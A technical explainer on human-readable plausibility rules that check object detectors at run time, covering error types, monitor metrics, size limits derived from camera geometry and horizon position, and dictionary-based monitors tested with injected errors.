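# Human-readable rules for checking object detectors at run time

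## What object detectors get wrong and what a runtime monitor can see

An object detector is a neural network that draws labelled boxes around objects in an image, such as cars, pedestrians or a runway. Automated cars and surveillance systems rely on object detectors, and aviation researchers are trying them out for landing aircraft. All detectors make mistakes. A runtime monitor is a separate component that watches the detector while it runs and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Some monitors are statistical models or neural networks. Others consist of rules that a person can read and dispute, such as "no pedestrian is four metres tall" or "a car does not turn into a tram between two frames".

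A detector still needs a runtime monitor even if it was tested before release. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that a detector learns from examples, so there is no written specification to verify it against, and that the range of possible images is far too large to test in full. They also want monitors to be simple, because simple components are easier to make reliable. This is a reason to use rules rather than a second neural network.

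### Boxes, matches and errors

For each object it finds, a detector outputs a box, a class label and a confidence score. The raw output usually contains several overlapping boxes for one object, and a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the one with the highest score. Engineers then set a confidence threshold, and the system ignores any box that scores below it. Raising the threshold removes some boxes that contain no object, but also some that contain real ones.

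To find out whether a box is right, a tester compares it with the ground truth, meaning the correct boxes and labels. The usual yardstick is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Suppose the correct box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes overlap by 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 3,000 / 5,000 = 0.6. Most studies accept an IoU of 0.5 or more, so this box passes. It would count as an error in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which required 0.7 for runways seen from a landing aircraft. A detector's measured failure rate therefore depends partly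 on the threshold the tester chose.

Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, list four ways in which the output can be wrong:

- a missed object: a real object for which the detector reports no box
- a ghost detection: a box where no such object exists
- a wrong class: a pedestrian labelled as a car
- a wrong size: a box much too large or too small

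*TIDE* (2020), a widely used toolbox for sorting detector errors, has a finer list that adds duplicates, where two boxes mark the same object. It also accounts for the way one mistake can count twice. For example, a pedestrian labelled as a car is both a false detection of a car and a missed pedestrian.

Missed objects differ from other errors because the detector produces no box for a monitor to inspect. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) estimates an error probability for every predicted box, so it has to count missed objects separately. Missed objects are not rare. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) ran the detector YOLOv8 on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. It found 64.3% of the annotated people and gave no warning about the rest.

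A wrong class can do as much harm. In March 2018 a test car from Uber's automated-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software first labelled her a vehicle, switched between vehicle and unknown object several times, settled for a while on bicycle, and never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was walking into the car's lane. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. That software combined laser, radar and camera data, but a camera detector can also make the error of changing an object's label from frame to frame.

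### Signals that remain in operation

A runtime monitor has no direct measurement to check an object detector against, unlike a boiler monitor, which can compare the pressure with a limit. The detector itself is there to find out whether a pedestrian really stands at a given spot, and ground truth exists only for annotated test data. Cheng and colleagues name four indirect signals that a monitor can use instead: a second sensor, consistency over time, prior knowledge about the world, and the activity inside the network.

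With a second sensor, the monitor can compare two views of the same scene. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026) combines this comparison with prior knowledge. The method takes the position, size and heading that a network has predicted for a vehicle, computes the radar echo such a vehicle should produce, and measures how far the real radar points lie from it. But a second sensor costs money and can also fail. In *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021) give this as one reason for building a monitor that needs no second kind of sensor.

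A monitor can check consistency over time using only the detector's own output. Objects do not vanish in the open, appear from nowhere in front of a car, or change kind. But the monitor has to wait for the next frame, and the car keeps moving in the meantime. The Tempe car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour, so at ten frames per second it would have travelled another two metres with each extra frame.

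Prior knowledge includes facts such as how tall people are and where cars can stand. Ferreira and colleagues caution that experts must design mechanisms based on domain knowledge anew for every task, and that these mechanisms seem to raise more false alarms (alarms on correct detections) than general methods.

The fourth signal, the detector's internal activations, is available only because the detector is a neural network. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) summarises the activations inside a detector for laser scans and trains a small second network to predict from these summaries whether the detector has missed something. Such a monitor can respond to an object that has no box, whereas a rule about single boxes cannot, and a rule about time can do so only if the detector reported the object in an earlier frame. Readable rules are strongest on ghost detections, wrong classes and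 wrong sizes, but a pedestrian the detector never detected may be more dangerous.

### Plausibility rules

A plausibility rule is a human-readable condition that a correct detection should satisfy. It concerns the class, position and size of a bounding box, and how these change over time. Chen and colleagues express such conditions in logic by dividing the image into regions and assigning each box to the region that contains its centre. The following three rules are examples in simplified notation.

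A size rule limits how large an object of a given class may be at a given place in the image. Distant pedestrians fill few pixels, so a tall pedestrian box close to the horizon is suspect:

class = k and centre in region r ⇒ lower(k, r) ≤ size ≤ upper(k, r)

The two limits can come from the camera's geometry or from labelled images. In a small example by Chen and colleagues, labelled cars that moved into a certain region had sizes between 2.9 and 3, so a detected car of size 3.2 triggers the alarm "abnormal size".

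A location rule excludes a class from part of the image:

class = k ⇒ centre not in forbidden(k)

Their example is a pedestrian in a region where no training image contained one. It also shows a weakness of rules drawn from data, since a pedestrian can still appear where the training images had none.

The third rule compares two frames:

box a at time t − 1 and box b at time t show the same object ⇒ class(a) = class(b)

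The difficulty is deciding which boxes show the same object. Standard tracking software links boxes only if their classes agree, so when the detector relabels a car as a van, the tracker records one vehicle leaving and another arriving. Chen and colleagues hide the class while they link the boxes, then restore it and compare. In Tempe, the system would have broken such a rule as early as 5.2 seconds before impact, when the label first changed from vehicle (based on radar) to unknown object (based on the laser scanner). It is harder to say whether an alarm at that moment would have helped. That depends on how often the same system relabelled harmless objects, because an alarm that sounds too often soon loses its value. *Runtime Monitoring Abnormalities in Object Detection With Spatial and Temporal Abstractions* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later journal article on the same approach, divides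 the checks into spatial ones, which need only a single image, and temporal ones, which need a sequence.

A human-readable rule must state its limits and use quantities whose names mean something outside the network, and its alarm must include the limit that the box broke. An alarm might read "pedestrian, region 4, height 212 pixels, limit 140". An engineer can open the image, find a man standing on the back of a lorry, and decide whether to widen the limit. A condition such as "neuron 311 stays below 0.7" has an explicit limit but isn't human-readable, because "neuron 311" means nothing outside the network. Dario and colleagues likewise call rules over neuron values opaque and uninformative for system safety.

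Under this definition, a person must be able to inspect the rule but need not have written it. The monitor in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), for example, learns fuzzy rules from data, meaning rules whose conditions can be partly true.

### Unfamiliar inputs and stated conditions

Much of the research on monitoring instead uses learned detectors of out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning input unlike the training data. A learned OOD detector scores how unusual each input is and raises an alarm above a threshold. The simplest score is the network's own lack of confidence, which is a poor guide. When Cheng and colleagues showed 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits, it assigned about 4,000 of them to some digit with a probability between 0.95 and 1. Other methods record the activations that the training data produce inside the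 network and measure how far a new input lies from them. This distance is measured across many unnamed dimensions, so an engineer can't tell from the alarm why the input was flagged. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a website where visits by young users suddenly drop. The cause may be a marketing campaign aimed at older customers, a rival's sale or a broken data feed, but the engineer on duty sees the same statistical alert in each case.

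The similar abbreviation ODD stands for operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is meant to work. People write these conditions down, whereas the distribution in "out-of-distribution" is whatever the training data happened to contain. Uber required its test cars in Tempe to stay on mapped routes, drive below 45 miles per hour and avoid heavy rain and snow, but it set no limits on lighting. The crash happened at night, on a mapped route, at a permitted speed, so a check of the route, speed and weather limits would have raised no alarm.

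For the runway detector, Dario and colleagues define the domain by ranges for the aircraft's position and attitude, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of at most 10 degrees either way. Only about 64% of the existing training images fell within these ranges. In road traffic the domain is usually much vaguer, and Cheng and colleagues note that the collected data are often its only definition.

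A detector can be right about an input that is unfamiliar or outside the stated conditions, and it can fail on an ordinary one. Ferreira and colleagues therefore argue for judging monitors by the wrong predictions they catch. Dario and colleagues reserve "OOD monitor" for methods that use only the input, and put methods that use the detector's activations or boxes in a separate category for failures of the model itself. Their scheme groups plausibility rules with most learned OOD detectors, though most papers still call the learned methods OOD detectors.

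### Measuring a monitor

Researchers evaluate a monitor by running it on annotated data and comparing its alarms with the detector's actual errors. The following invented example has 100 images, and the monitor accepts or rejects each image as a whole. The detector's output for an image counts as wrong if it misses an object or includes a box that matches no annotated object.

| | Monitor rejects | Monitor accepts | Total |
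|---|---|---|---|
| Detector wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Detector right | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

Monitor precision is the share of alarms that were justified (12 of 16, or 75%). Monitor recall is the share of images the detector got wrong that set off an alarm (12 of 20, or 60%). The other three measures come from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022). Dario and colleagues use a simplified form, in which each measure is a share of all images. Safety gain is the share that is wrong and rejected (12%), residual hazard the share that is wrong and accepted (8%), and availability cost the share that is right but rejected (4%). Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the detector's error rate, here 20%, so it is easy to see how much of that error the monitor has removed.

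In the runway study, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the test images. A monitor that checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the stated ranges achieved a safety gain of 4.6%, with a residual hazard of 15.6% and an availability cost of 15.9%. Its precision was therefore about 22%, barely better than the 20% expected from rejecting images at random. The check may still be worth having, since its purpose is to enforce the operating conditions.

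Counting results by whole image can also credit a rule for an error it did not detect. If a rule wrongly fires on a correct box while the detector has missed a cyclist elsewhere in the image, the alarm still counts as a safety gain.

Per-image results also do not translate directly into accident rates. Guerin and colleagues put a simulated car with a pedestrian detector through 53 runs with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and image noise. Their monitor checked the contrast of the image and whether boxes appeared suddenly in front of the car. Measured per image, it did well, with a safety gain of 18.7%, a residual hazard of 6.0% and an availability cost of 6.5%. Measured per run, it prevented half of the collisions, which had ended 15% of the runs without the monitor. But the availability cost rose to 80%, because every alarm stopped the car and ended the run, so even a modest rate of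 false alarms per image can make a car stop too often over a whole drive.

Monitors that output a score need two further measures, which do not depend on one chosen threshold. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. If the monitor targets errors, it is the chance that a random image the detector got wrong scores higher than a random one it got right. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the positives. The positives are usually the inputs that should trigger an alarm, but some papers on OOD detection treat the familiar inputs as the positives. FPR95 is then the share of unfamiliar inputs the monitor accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones.

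Yatbaz and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.704 for their best monitor of missed objects, and at 95% recall it flags 75.9% of the frames in which the detector missed nothing. Since only about 15% of their test frames contained a miss, fewer than one alarm in five would be correct at that setting. A plausibility rule with fixed limits outputs only yes or no, so it has one recall and one false alarm rate, whereas both rates depend on the chosen threshold for a monitor that outputs a score. To compare the two fairly, a tester has to either fix a threshold for the score or vary the rule's limits.

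## Deriving a size limit from camera geometry

An engineer can calculate the limits of a size rule from the camera's position, using only school geometry and no labelled images. When the rule goes wrong, the engineer can usually identify which assumption failed.

KITTI, a widely used collection of road scenes recorded from a car, has convenient numbers for this. Its images are 375 pixels high, and its colour cameras have a focal length of about 721 pixels. *3D Bounding Box Estimation for Autonomous Vehicles by Cascaded Geometric Constraints* (Fang, Zhou and Liu, 2019) gives the height of the cameras above the road as 1.65 metres.

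### A cap on box height

In the pinhole model of a camera, light from each point of the scene travels in a straight line through one small hole and lands on a sensor behind it. An object of height H at distance Z forms a triangle with the hole, and its image forms a smaller triangle of the same shape on the other side. The image height h therefore relates to the focal length f as H relates to Z:

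h = f · H / Z

When f is in pixels, so is h. A 1.75 m tall pedestrian 10 m from the KITTI camera is 721 × 1.75 / 10 ≈ 126 pixels tall in the image, and about 25 at 50 m.

A single image gives the box height h but not the distance Z, so the simplest rule rejects any box taller than the tallest plausible person would appear at the nearest plausible distance. For a 2.1 m person at 3 m, the limit is 721 × 2.1 / 3 ≈ 505 pixels. The image has only 375 rows, so no box can break the rule. The limit would drop below the image height only if nobody could come closer than about 4 m, and people can come closer than that to a car.

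A size cap can catch some false detections of objects that stay further away. A traffic light 1 m tall and at least 5 m from the camera can appear at most 144 pixels tall, so a "traffic light" 200 pixels tall triggers an alarm. But a real traffic light 60 m away is only 12 pixels tall, so a ghost detection of 120 pixels at that distance would be ten times too large and still pass.

Chen and colleagues split the image into regions with separate size limits, which helps because objects near the horizon are usually far away. Camera geometry makes even finer limits possible, with a separate one for every row of the image.

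### Height measured from the horizon

Suppose the camera is level, at height c above flat ground. Everything at the camera's own height then appears on the horizon line, however far away it is. A point on the ground lies c below that level, so at distance Z it appears f · c / Z pixels below the horizon. For a person standing on the ground, two measurements of the box now depend on distance in the same way:

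box height: h = f · H / Z

horizon to box bottom: y = f · c / Z

Dividing one by the other gives

h / y = H / c, or H = c · h / y

Distance and focal length cancel, so the monitor needs only the camera height and the row of the horizon. The result is easy to check by eye. If a person is as tall as the camera is high, the top of their head is on the horizon at every distance, and a taller person's head is above it.

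The rule for pedestrians becomes:

class = pedestrian and feet on the ground ⇒ c · h / y ≤ 2.1 m

A box 300 pixels tall whose bottom edge is 60 pixels below the horizon passes the plain cap of 505 pixels. But the ground rule gives it a height of 1.65 × 300 / 60 = 8.25 m and raises an alarm, which can show the computed height next to the limit.

*Putting Objects in Perspective* (Hoiem, Efros and Hebert, 2008) gives a full derivation of the same relation for tilted cameras. The exact formula includes the tilt, but the correction is tiny when the tilt is small. If the horizon lies 30 rows from the centre of a KITTI image and the top of the box is 100 rows from it, the short formula is off by about 0.6%. Hoiem and colleagues list the conditions that make the short formula inaccurate, with the most important first: an object that isn't on the ground, a very large tilt such as an overhead view,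 and a wide-angle lens. A surveillance camera pointing steeply down from a ceiling therefore needs the exact formula.

Errors in the camera height have little effect, much less than errors in the horizon. If passengers and luggage lower the car by 5 cm, every computed height is off by 3%.

### One degree of pitch

A car's nose dips when it brakes and rises when it accelerates. This rotation is called pitch, and it shifts the whole scene up or down in the image. One degree of pitch shifts the horizon in KITTI images by 721 × tan 1° ≈ 12.6 pixels.

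A 1.75 m pedestrian at 50 m is about 25 pixels tall, with feet 24 pixels below the true horizon. When the car brakes and its nose dips by one degree, the scene moves up in the image. A monitor that still uses the old horizon row then places the feet only 11.2 pixels below it and computes a height of 1.65 × 25.2 / 11.2 ≈ 3.7 m, which triggers a false alarm. At 10 m, the same error gives a height of 1.96 m, which passes the check.

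| Distance | Box height | Feet below true horizon | Computed height, nose 1° down | Computed height, nose 1° up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 126 px | 119 px | 1.96 m | 1.58 m |
| 20 m | 63 px | 59 px | 2.22 m | 1.44 m |
| 30 m | 42 px | 40 px | 2.56 m | 1.33 m |
| 50 m | 25 px | 24 px | 3.72 m | 1.14 m |

In general, a nose-down error of angle θ turns the true height H into

H / (1 − Z · tan θ / c)

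A longer lens doesn't help, because this formula doesn't include the focal length either. With a one-degree error and a limit of 2.1 m, a person 1.75 m tall triggers a false alarm at distances beyond about 16 m. At about 95 m, the person's feet lie on the assumed horizon, so the computed height is infinite.

One degree is a realistic figure. Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, used KITTI's laser scans to measure the true position of the horizon and found that it varied by about 10 pixels, or 0.8 degrees, either way. The car's suspension and slopes in the road cause this variation.

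One remedy is to estimate the horizon separately in each image. Hoiem and colleagues did this for street photographs from unknown cameras, using the overall look of the scene, the visible surfaces and the detected objects. Their mean error was 3.8% of the image height, or about 1.6 degrees at the focal length they call typical. For a camera bolted to a car, assuming that it stays at its mounted angle is more accurate. A motion sensor in the car can measure pitch directly, but it can't detect a change of slope ahead.

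Another remedy is to build the uncertainty into the rule. If the horizon may be wrong by e pixels, the monitor raises an alarm only when the box is too tall even under the most favourable horizon:

c · h / (y + e) > 2.1 m

With e = 12.6 pixels, the rule flags anything taller than about 2.3 m at 10 m from the camera, and anything taller than 3.2 m at 50 m. The limit is stricter at close range, where mistakes are most urgent. A fixed limit of 3.2 m would be needlessly lenient there.

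The monitor can also compare boxes in the same image. A pitch error makes all distant people seem too tall, while a ghost detection is usually the only box with an odd size. But if the horizon is estimated from the detector's boxes, errors in the boxes also affect the horizon. In one image from Hoiem and colleagues, a row of false detections along a building's windows pulled the estimated horizon away from its true position, and the system then missed a car.

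### Slopes, hidden feet, posters and children

A constant slope causes no error, because the car tilts with the road, but a change of slope ahead of the car does. If the road has risen by 87 cm at a distance of 50 m, a pedestrian there looks 3.7 m tall, as with one degree of pitch. The tolerance e can cover gentle changes, and a map with road heights can cover steep ones. Limits read from labelled images account only for the slopes of the roads in those images.

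Raised ground inflates the estimated height by the same proportion at every distance, even close to the car. Someone on a pavement 15 cm above the road is estimated to be 10% taller than they are, so a man of 1.95 m is estimated at 2.15 m and breaks the limit. Raising the limit to about 2.35 m solves this, but doesn't help with a person of 1.75 m on a lorry bed 1 m high, who is estimated at 4.4 m. The formula fails altogether for people on a footbridge, since their feet are above the horizon. The monitor should treat such boxes under a separate rule with its own message, "not standing on this ground", so that an engineer doesn't see a nonsensical height.

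The formula also works only if the feet are visible. If the horizon runs through the middle of a KITTI image, the feet of anyone closer than about 6.3 m are outside the picture. For a 2 m tall man standing 4 m away, the formula then gives a height of 2.2 m. Fang and colleagues treat a car as cut off when its box comes within 10 pixels of the image border, and a monitor can use the same test to decide when to suspend the size rule. If only the top of the box is cut off, the real object is at least as tall as computed, so the monitor can keep the upper limit and suspend only any lower limit.

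Parked cars also hide pedestrians' feet in the middle of the image. If a car hides the lowest 1 m of a 1.9 m tall man and the detector draws its box around the visible part, the computed height is about 2.3 m. A practical safeguard is to skip the rule when the bottom edge of a box lies inside another box.

The alarm is often right about posters. A 3 m tall figure on a billboard, with its feet 1 m above the road, gets an estimated height of 7.6 m, and the alarm is correct because there is no pedestrian. A life-size figure near the ground passes whatever limits are chosen. Reflections in a shop window also pass, because the mirrored person appears to stand on the same ground behind the glass. A reflection in a wet road appears upside down below the real feet. For a person 1.75 m tall, a box around the reflection alone gives a height of 0.85 m, while a box around both person and reflection gives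 1.70 m, which is a normal height for an adult.

A lower height limit can wrongly flag children. Hoiem and colleagues describe adult height by a mean of 1.70 m and a standard deviation of 8.5 cm. Limits set three standard deviations either side of the mean, at about 1.45 and 1.96 m, would flag most primary school children. A limit low enough for a toddler, say 0.7 m, would not flag the reflection in the wet road. Even that limit could flag a 1 m child standing 50 m away, because pitch can reduce the child's estimated height to 0.65 m. If the car responds to an alarm by ignoring the box, it is better to have no lower limit for pedestrians.

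Cars are easier because their heights vary less. Fang and colleagues report that the average KITTI car is 1.52 m high, 1.64 m wide and 3.86 m long, with little variation.

### Why a detector may not learn this by itself

The relation between an object's size and its place is so regular that a network trained on thousands of street scenes might be expected to learn it, as people have. Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, showed 96 students drawings of scenes for 150 milliseconds each and asked whether a named object had been at a marked spot. Some objects floated, stood in an unlikely place or were the wrong size, like a fire hydrant larger than a building. The researchers measured how well the students distinguished presence from absence using d′, which is 0 for guessing and higher for better performance. It was 1.70 for normal objects and 0.61 for objects of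 the wrong size, the lowest of any condition.

By size, Biederman and colleagues meant size relative to the scene. A kitchen chair can take up more of the picture than a refrigerator at the back of the room and less than a cup at the front, so a plain cap on box height is a weak check. In a second experiment, 48 people knew in advance where to look and only had to judge whether something was wrong with the object. They caught 88% of violations but also objected to about 10% of normal objects. People could notice a violation at a glance, even though the violation made the object harder to recognise.

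*Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes* (Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues, 2017) compared people with object detectors. Sixty people had one second to find an object, such as a toothbrush, in a computer-drawn room. In some rooms the object was three to four times too large. People missed the oversized objects more often, even when they looked straight at them (24% of the time, against 12% for objects of normal size). When the researchers enlarged the whole room along with the toothbrush, people found it almost every time, so the misses came from the mismatch between the object's size and the scene.

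Three detectors of the time, Faster R-CNN, R-FCN and YOLO, had no such difficulty with the giant objects, but they made other mistakes that people rarely made. Faster R-CNN, for example, gave a probability of 0.5 that a computer keyboard near a hand was a mobile phone, although the keyboard was five times as large as the hand. Eckstein and colleagues conclude that people miss the occasional giant object as a side effect of a useful habit, quickly dismissing lookalikes of the wrong size.

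A separate monitor can make that trade-off less severe. The detector reports both the keyboard and the giant toothbrush, and the size rule flags them. The toothbrush alarm is false, but the box remains, so the system can decide what to do with it.

The detectors of 2017 behaved like this because they applied the same filters everywhere in the image, and because engineers commonly train such networks on randomly resized and cropped pictures so that they recognise objects at any scale. That training weakens the link between size and position that the ground rule relies on.

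A network can also learn one of the two distance formulas without the other. Van Dijk and de Croon studied MonoDepth, a network that estimates distance from a single image, by pasting cars into KITTI scenes. When they moved a car up the image without shrinking it, the estimated distance grew roughly as it should. When they shrank the car but left its wheels in place, the estimate did not change. MonoDepth had in effect learned Z = f · c / y and made no use of Z = f · H / h. The size rule compares the distances from these two formulas, so a network that uses only one formula cannot make the comparison. MonoDepth also only partly corrected for pitch. When the real horizon moved by 10 pixels, the horizon in its depth maps moved by about 6.

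The 2017 detectors are now dated, and later studies tested other kinds of model, mostly vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) found that 18 such models, and two detectors that search for any object named in text, did markedly worse when objects appeared in unexpected surroundings. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) similarly reports that a fitting scene helps vision-language models name an object and an unfitting one hinders them. These results resemble human behaviour more than that of the 2017 detectors. But both studies varied whether an object belonged in its scene, and neither tested the effect of its size.

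Studies that tested size found mixed results. *SpatiaLab* (2026) reports that vision-language models tend to assume an object is the usual size for its category. They answer as if proportions were normal even when shown toy miniatures or architectural models with altered proportions. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) gradually enlarged the farther of two objects and shrank the nearer one. Some models then misjudged which was closer, while a Qwen model was hardly affected by size but remained near chance throughout. *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026) asked people and models to find the object that did not fit a scene spatially. People found it in 80% to 87% of cases, depending on the type of scene, and the models in 5% to 31%, where guessing gives about 8%. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer systems have overtaken, so the gap may be smaller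 now.

None of these studies repeats the giant-target experiment with a current object detector, so it is unclear whether today's detectors still ignore size. The case for the rule holds either way, because a detector receives only pixels and isn't given the camera's height. A network could learn that height from thousands of images taken from one car, but what it learned would be wrong for a van whose camera is half a metre higher. An engineer can adapt the rule to the van by changing one number, the camera height.

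### Geometry tested on real detections

The earliest measurements come from using geometry inside the detector. Hoiem and colleagues combined detectors with estimates of the horizon, the camera height and the visible surfaces, and tested them on 422 street images with 923 cars and 720 pedestrians. With one of the best pedestrian detectors of the time, the share of pedestrians found rose from 57% to 66% at one ghost detection per image. For cars it rose from 45% to 50%. Boxes of the wrong scale, above the horizon or in the middle of the ground usually disappeared. Ghost pedestrians in plausible places did not, and a size rule would miss them too. A monitor could not achieve the full gain, because it only judges the boxes it receives, while the combined system could also promote weak detections that fitted the scene.

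Fang and colleagues came closer to a monitor. Their network estimates a three-dimensional box for each car that a detector has found in a KITTI image, and they then check the result against four expectations:

- The car has roughly the usual dimensions.
- Its vertical position fits a camera 1.65 m above the road.
- Cars of similar height look smaller the further away they are.
- Neighbouring cars whose boxes overlap are at similar distances.

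The paper reports that about 1% of the car detections were obviously wrong and easy to identify from vertical position alone. Combining the expectations removed almost 5% of harder cases. The paper illustrates the filter with example images but doesn't count how many real cars the filter removed, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

In the same paper, Fang and colleagues grouped the cars in the training data by vertical position. The centres of the groups lay 1.29, 1.73 and 2.22 m below the camera, whereas on perfectly flat ground they would all be at 1.65 m. Because the simple ground rule assumes flat ground, it would overestimate the height of a car at 1.29 m by 28% and underestimate that of a car at 2.22 m by about 26%.

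A laser scanner can remove much of this uncertainty by measuring the ground. Vivekanandan, Maier and Zöllner (2022), in *Plausibility Verification For 3D Object Detectors Using Energy-Based Optimization*, check the three-dimensional car boxes of a camera network called MonoRUn in this way. They express each expectation as an "energy", a number that is zero for a perfect fit and grows with the deviation. For height above the ground it is the squared gap between the bottom of the box and the measured road:

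E = (height of box bottom − height of ground)²

The program rejects a box if this energy exceeds 0.5, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.7 m. Another energy measures whether the car is upright on the road. Boxes that pass then go through two slower tests, in which the program fits a typical car shape to the laser points and compares that shape's outline with the car's outline in the image. The shape test catches errors that a height check can't, such as a lorry labelled as a car.

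On the easy part of KITTI, the filter clearly reduced ghost detections. Vivekanandan and colleagues chose the threshold using artificial errors, which they made by shifting boxes at random or lifting them off the ground, so the KITTI result is the more informative one. The method covers only 30 m ahead and behind and 15 m to either side. It also rejected some real cars when the laser data were noisy or blurred by motion. The full check took 680 milliseconds per box on an ordinary processor, and a car at 50 km/h travels more than nine metres in that time. Most of that time went into fitting the shape. The height test requires only a subtraction and a square, and it is also the part that a person can most easily read and dispute.

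*Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* goes beyond size and position to a vehicle's heading. The program turns the predicted box in steps of one degree, up to ten degrees either way, and keeps the angle at which the expected radar echo best fits the real one. On 1,192 test frames, this reduced the spread of the heading errors by 19% and the share of frames with an error of five degrees or more from 23.7% to 15.9%.

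The conditions were favourable, with one test vehicle indoors, within 25 m of a stationary sensor, and settings tuned to that sensor. The researchers also gave the program the correct headings for 7,324 other frames, so the best correction was zero. It still turned the box by 3.35 degrees on average, almost as much as the network's average error of 3.5 degrees on the test frames. A physical check of this kind can catch large errors, but with an alarm limit of two or three degrees, most alarms would come from the check's own inaccuracy.

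## Limits read from training labels, tested with injected errors

The geometric size rule needs the camera's height and the horizon's row in the image. An engineer with labelled images can instead read the limits from the labels. If all the labelled cars in one part of the image are 48 to 60 pixels tall, a detected car 90 pixels tall there is suspect. Chen and colleagues built one monitor on this idea and another that compares successive frames. They tested both monitors first on errors they had inserted themselves and then on the output of a real detector.

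### A dictionary of sizes

Chen and colleagues call their first monitor data-label abstraction. Abstraction here means replacing many individual labels with a summary that covers them all. For each class, the program keeps a dictionary of the image regions in which a labelled object of that class had its centre, with the smallest and largest size seen in each. It goes through the labels one at a time:

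- If the dictionary has no entry for the region, the program adds one, with both limits equal to the size of the new label.
- If there is an entry and the size lies within its limits, nothing changes.
- If the size lies outside the limits, the program moves the nearer limit to the new size.

Here is the procedure on five invented labels, with box height in pixels as the size:

| Label | Class | Region | Height | Entry afterwards |
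|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | car | A | 60 | car in A: 60 to 60 |
| 2 | car | A | 48 | car in A: 48 to 60 |
| 3 | car | B | 110 | car in B: 110 to 110 |
| 4 | car | A | 55 | car in A: 48 to 60 |
| 5 | pedestrian | B | 140 | pedestrian in B: 140 to 140 |

In operation, the monitor looks up every detected box. A car 52 pixels tall in region A passes, and one 75 pixels tall triggers the alarm "abnormal size". A pedestrian of any height in region A triggers "abnormal location", because the pedestrian dictionary has no entry for A. A car 112 pixels tall in region B also triggers a size alarm, but this alarm is almost certainly false, because the car is only two pixels taller than the single car in the training labels for that region.

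An entry can also cover several consecutive frames. With two frames, the dictionary contains pairs such as "car in A, then car in B" or "car in A, then gone". Labelled objects normally leave the picture at its left and right edges, so the dictionary has pairs ending in "gone" for the edge regions. If a car vanishes from the middle of the road, the monitor finds no matching pair and reports "object loss".

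For KITTI, Chen and colleagues divided the image into 9 × 6 = 54 regions, each 138 pixels wide and about 62 tall. They filled the dictionary from eleven recorded scenes and kept the others for testing. A tiny shift can move a box near the border of a region into the next one, so they suggest entering such labels in the neighbouring regions as well.

By construction, the monitor never raises an alarm on a label it was built from, a property Chen and colleagues call soundness. Cheng and colleagues contrast soundness with limits at three standard deviations from the mean, which assume that values follow a bell curve. Minimum and maximum limits don't require that assumption. But the guarantee covers only the training labels, not the new objects the monitor checks in operation.

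### Tracking with the classes hidden

The other monitor, called post-algorithm abstraction, looks for class flips by linking boxes between frames with their classes hidden, as described earlier.

Linking is harder without the classes. If a truck and a car drive close together and the tracker confuses them, each seems to turn into the other, and the monitor raises false alarms. Chen and colleagues let the monitor link an object to every box within a chosen radius of its expected position, and report a flip only if none of those boxes has the old class. In their example, the detector reports a truck and a car in one frame and a truck and a van in the next. Both new boxes are close enough to link to either old object. One is a truck, so the monitor raises no alarm for the truck, but neither is a car, so it reports a flip for the car.

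If two cars drive side by side and the detector relabels one as a van, the other car may lie within the radius and hide the class flip. The paper's claim that the monitor is guaranteed to detect class flips as long as the tracker's error stays within the radius therefore seems too strong. A wider radius reduces false alarms but hides more flips. Chen and colleagues set the radius to zero in their experiments.

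### Results with injected errors

Fault injection means putting known errors into a system to see whether a safeguard catches them. Chen and colleagues randomly changed classes and boxes in the ground truth of the test scenes, then ran the monitors on the result.

| Alarm | Errors injected | Errors caught | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal location | 34 | 27 | 5 | 79% | 84% |
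| Abnormal size | 50 | 47 | 6 | 94% | 89% |
| Object loss | 112 | 109 | 10 | 97% | 92% |
| Class flip | 180 | 180 | 2 | 100% | 99% |

The location rule did worst. Chen and colleagues blame the lack of variety in the eleven scenes, because some correct objects appeared where the dictionary had no entry for their class. They expect more scenes to help. More scenes would reduce the false alarms, but they can only add entries to the dictionary, so the rule would also accept more misplaced objects, and recall would stay the same or fall.

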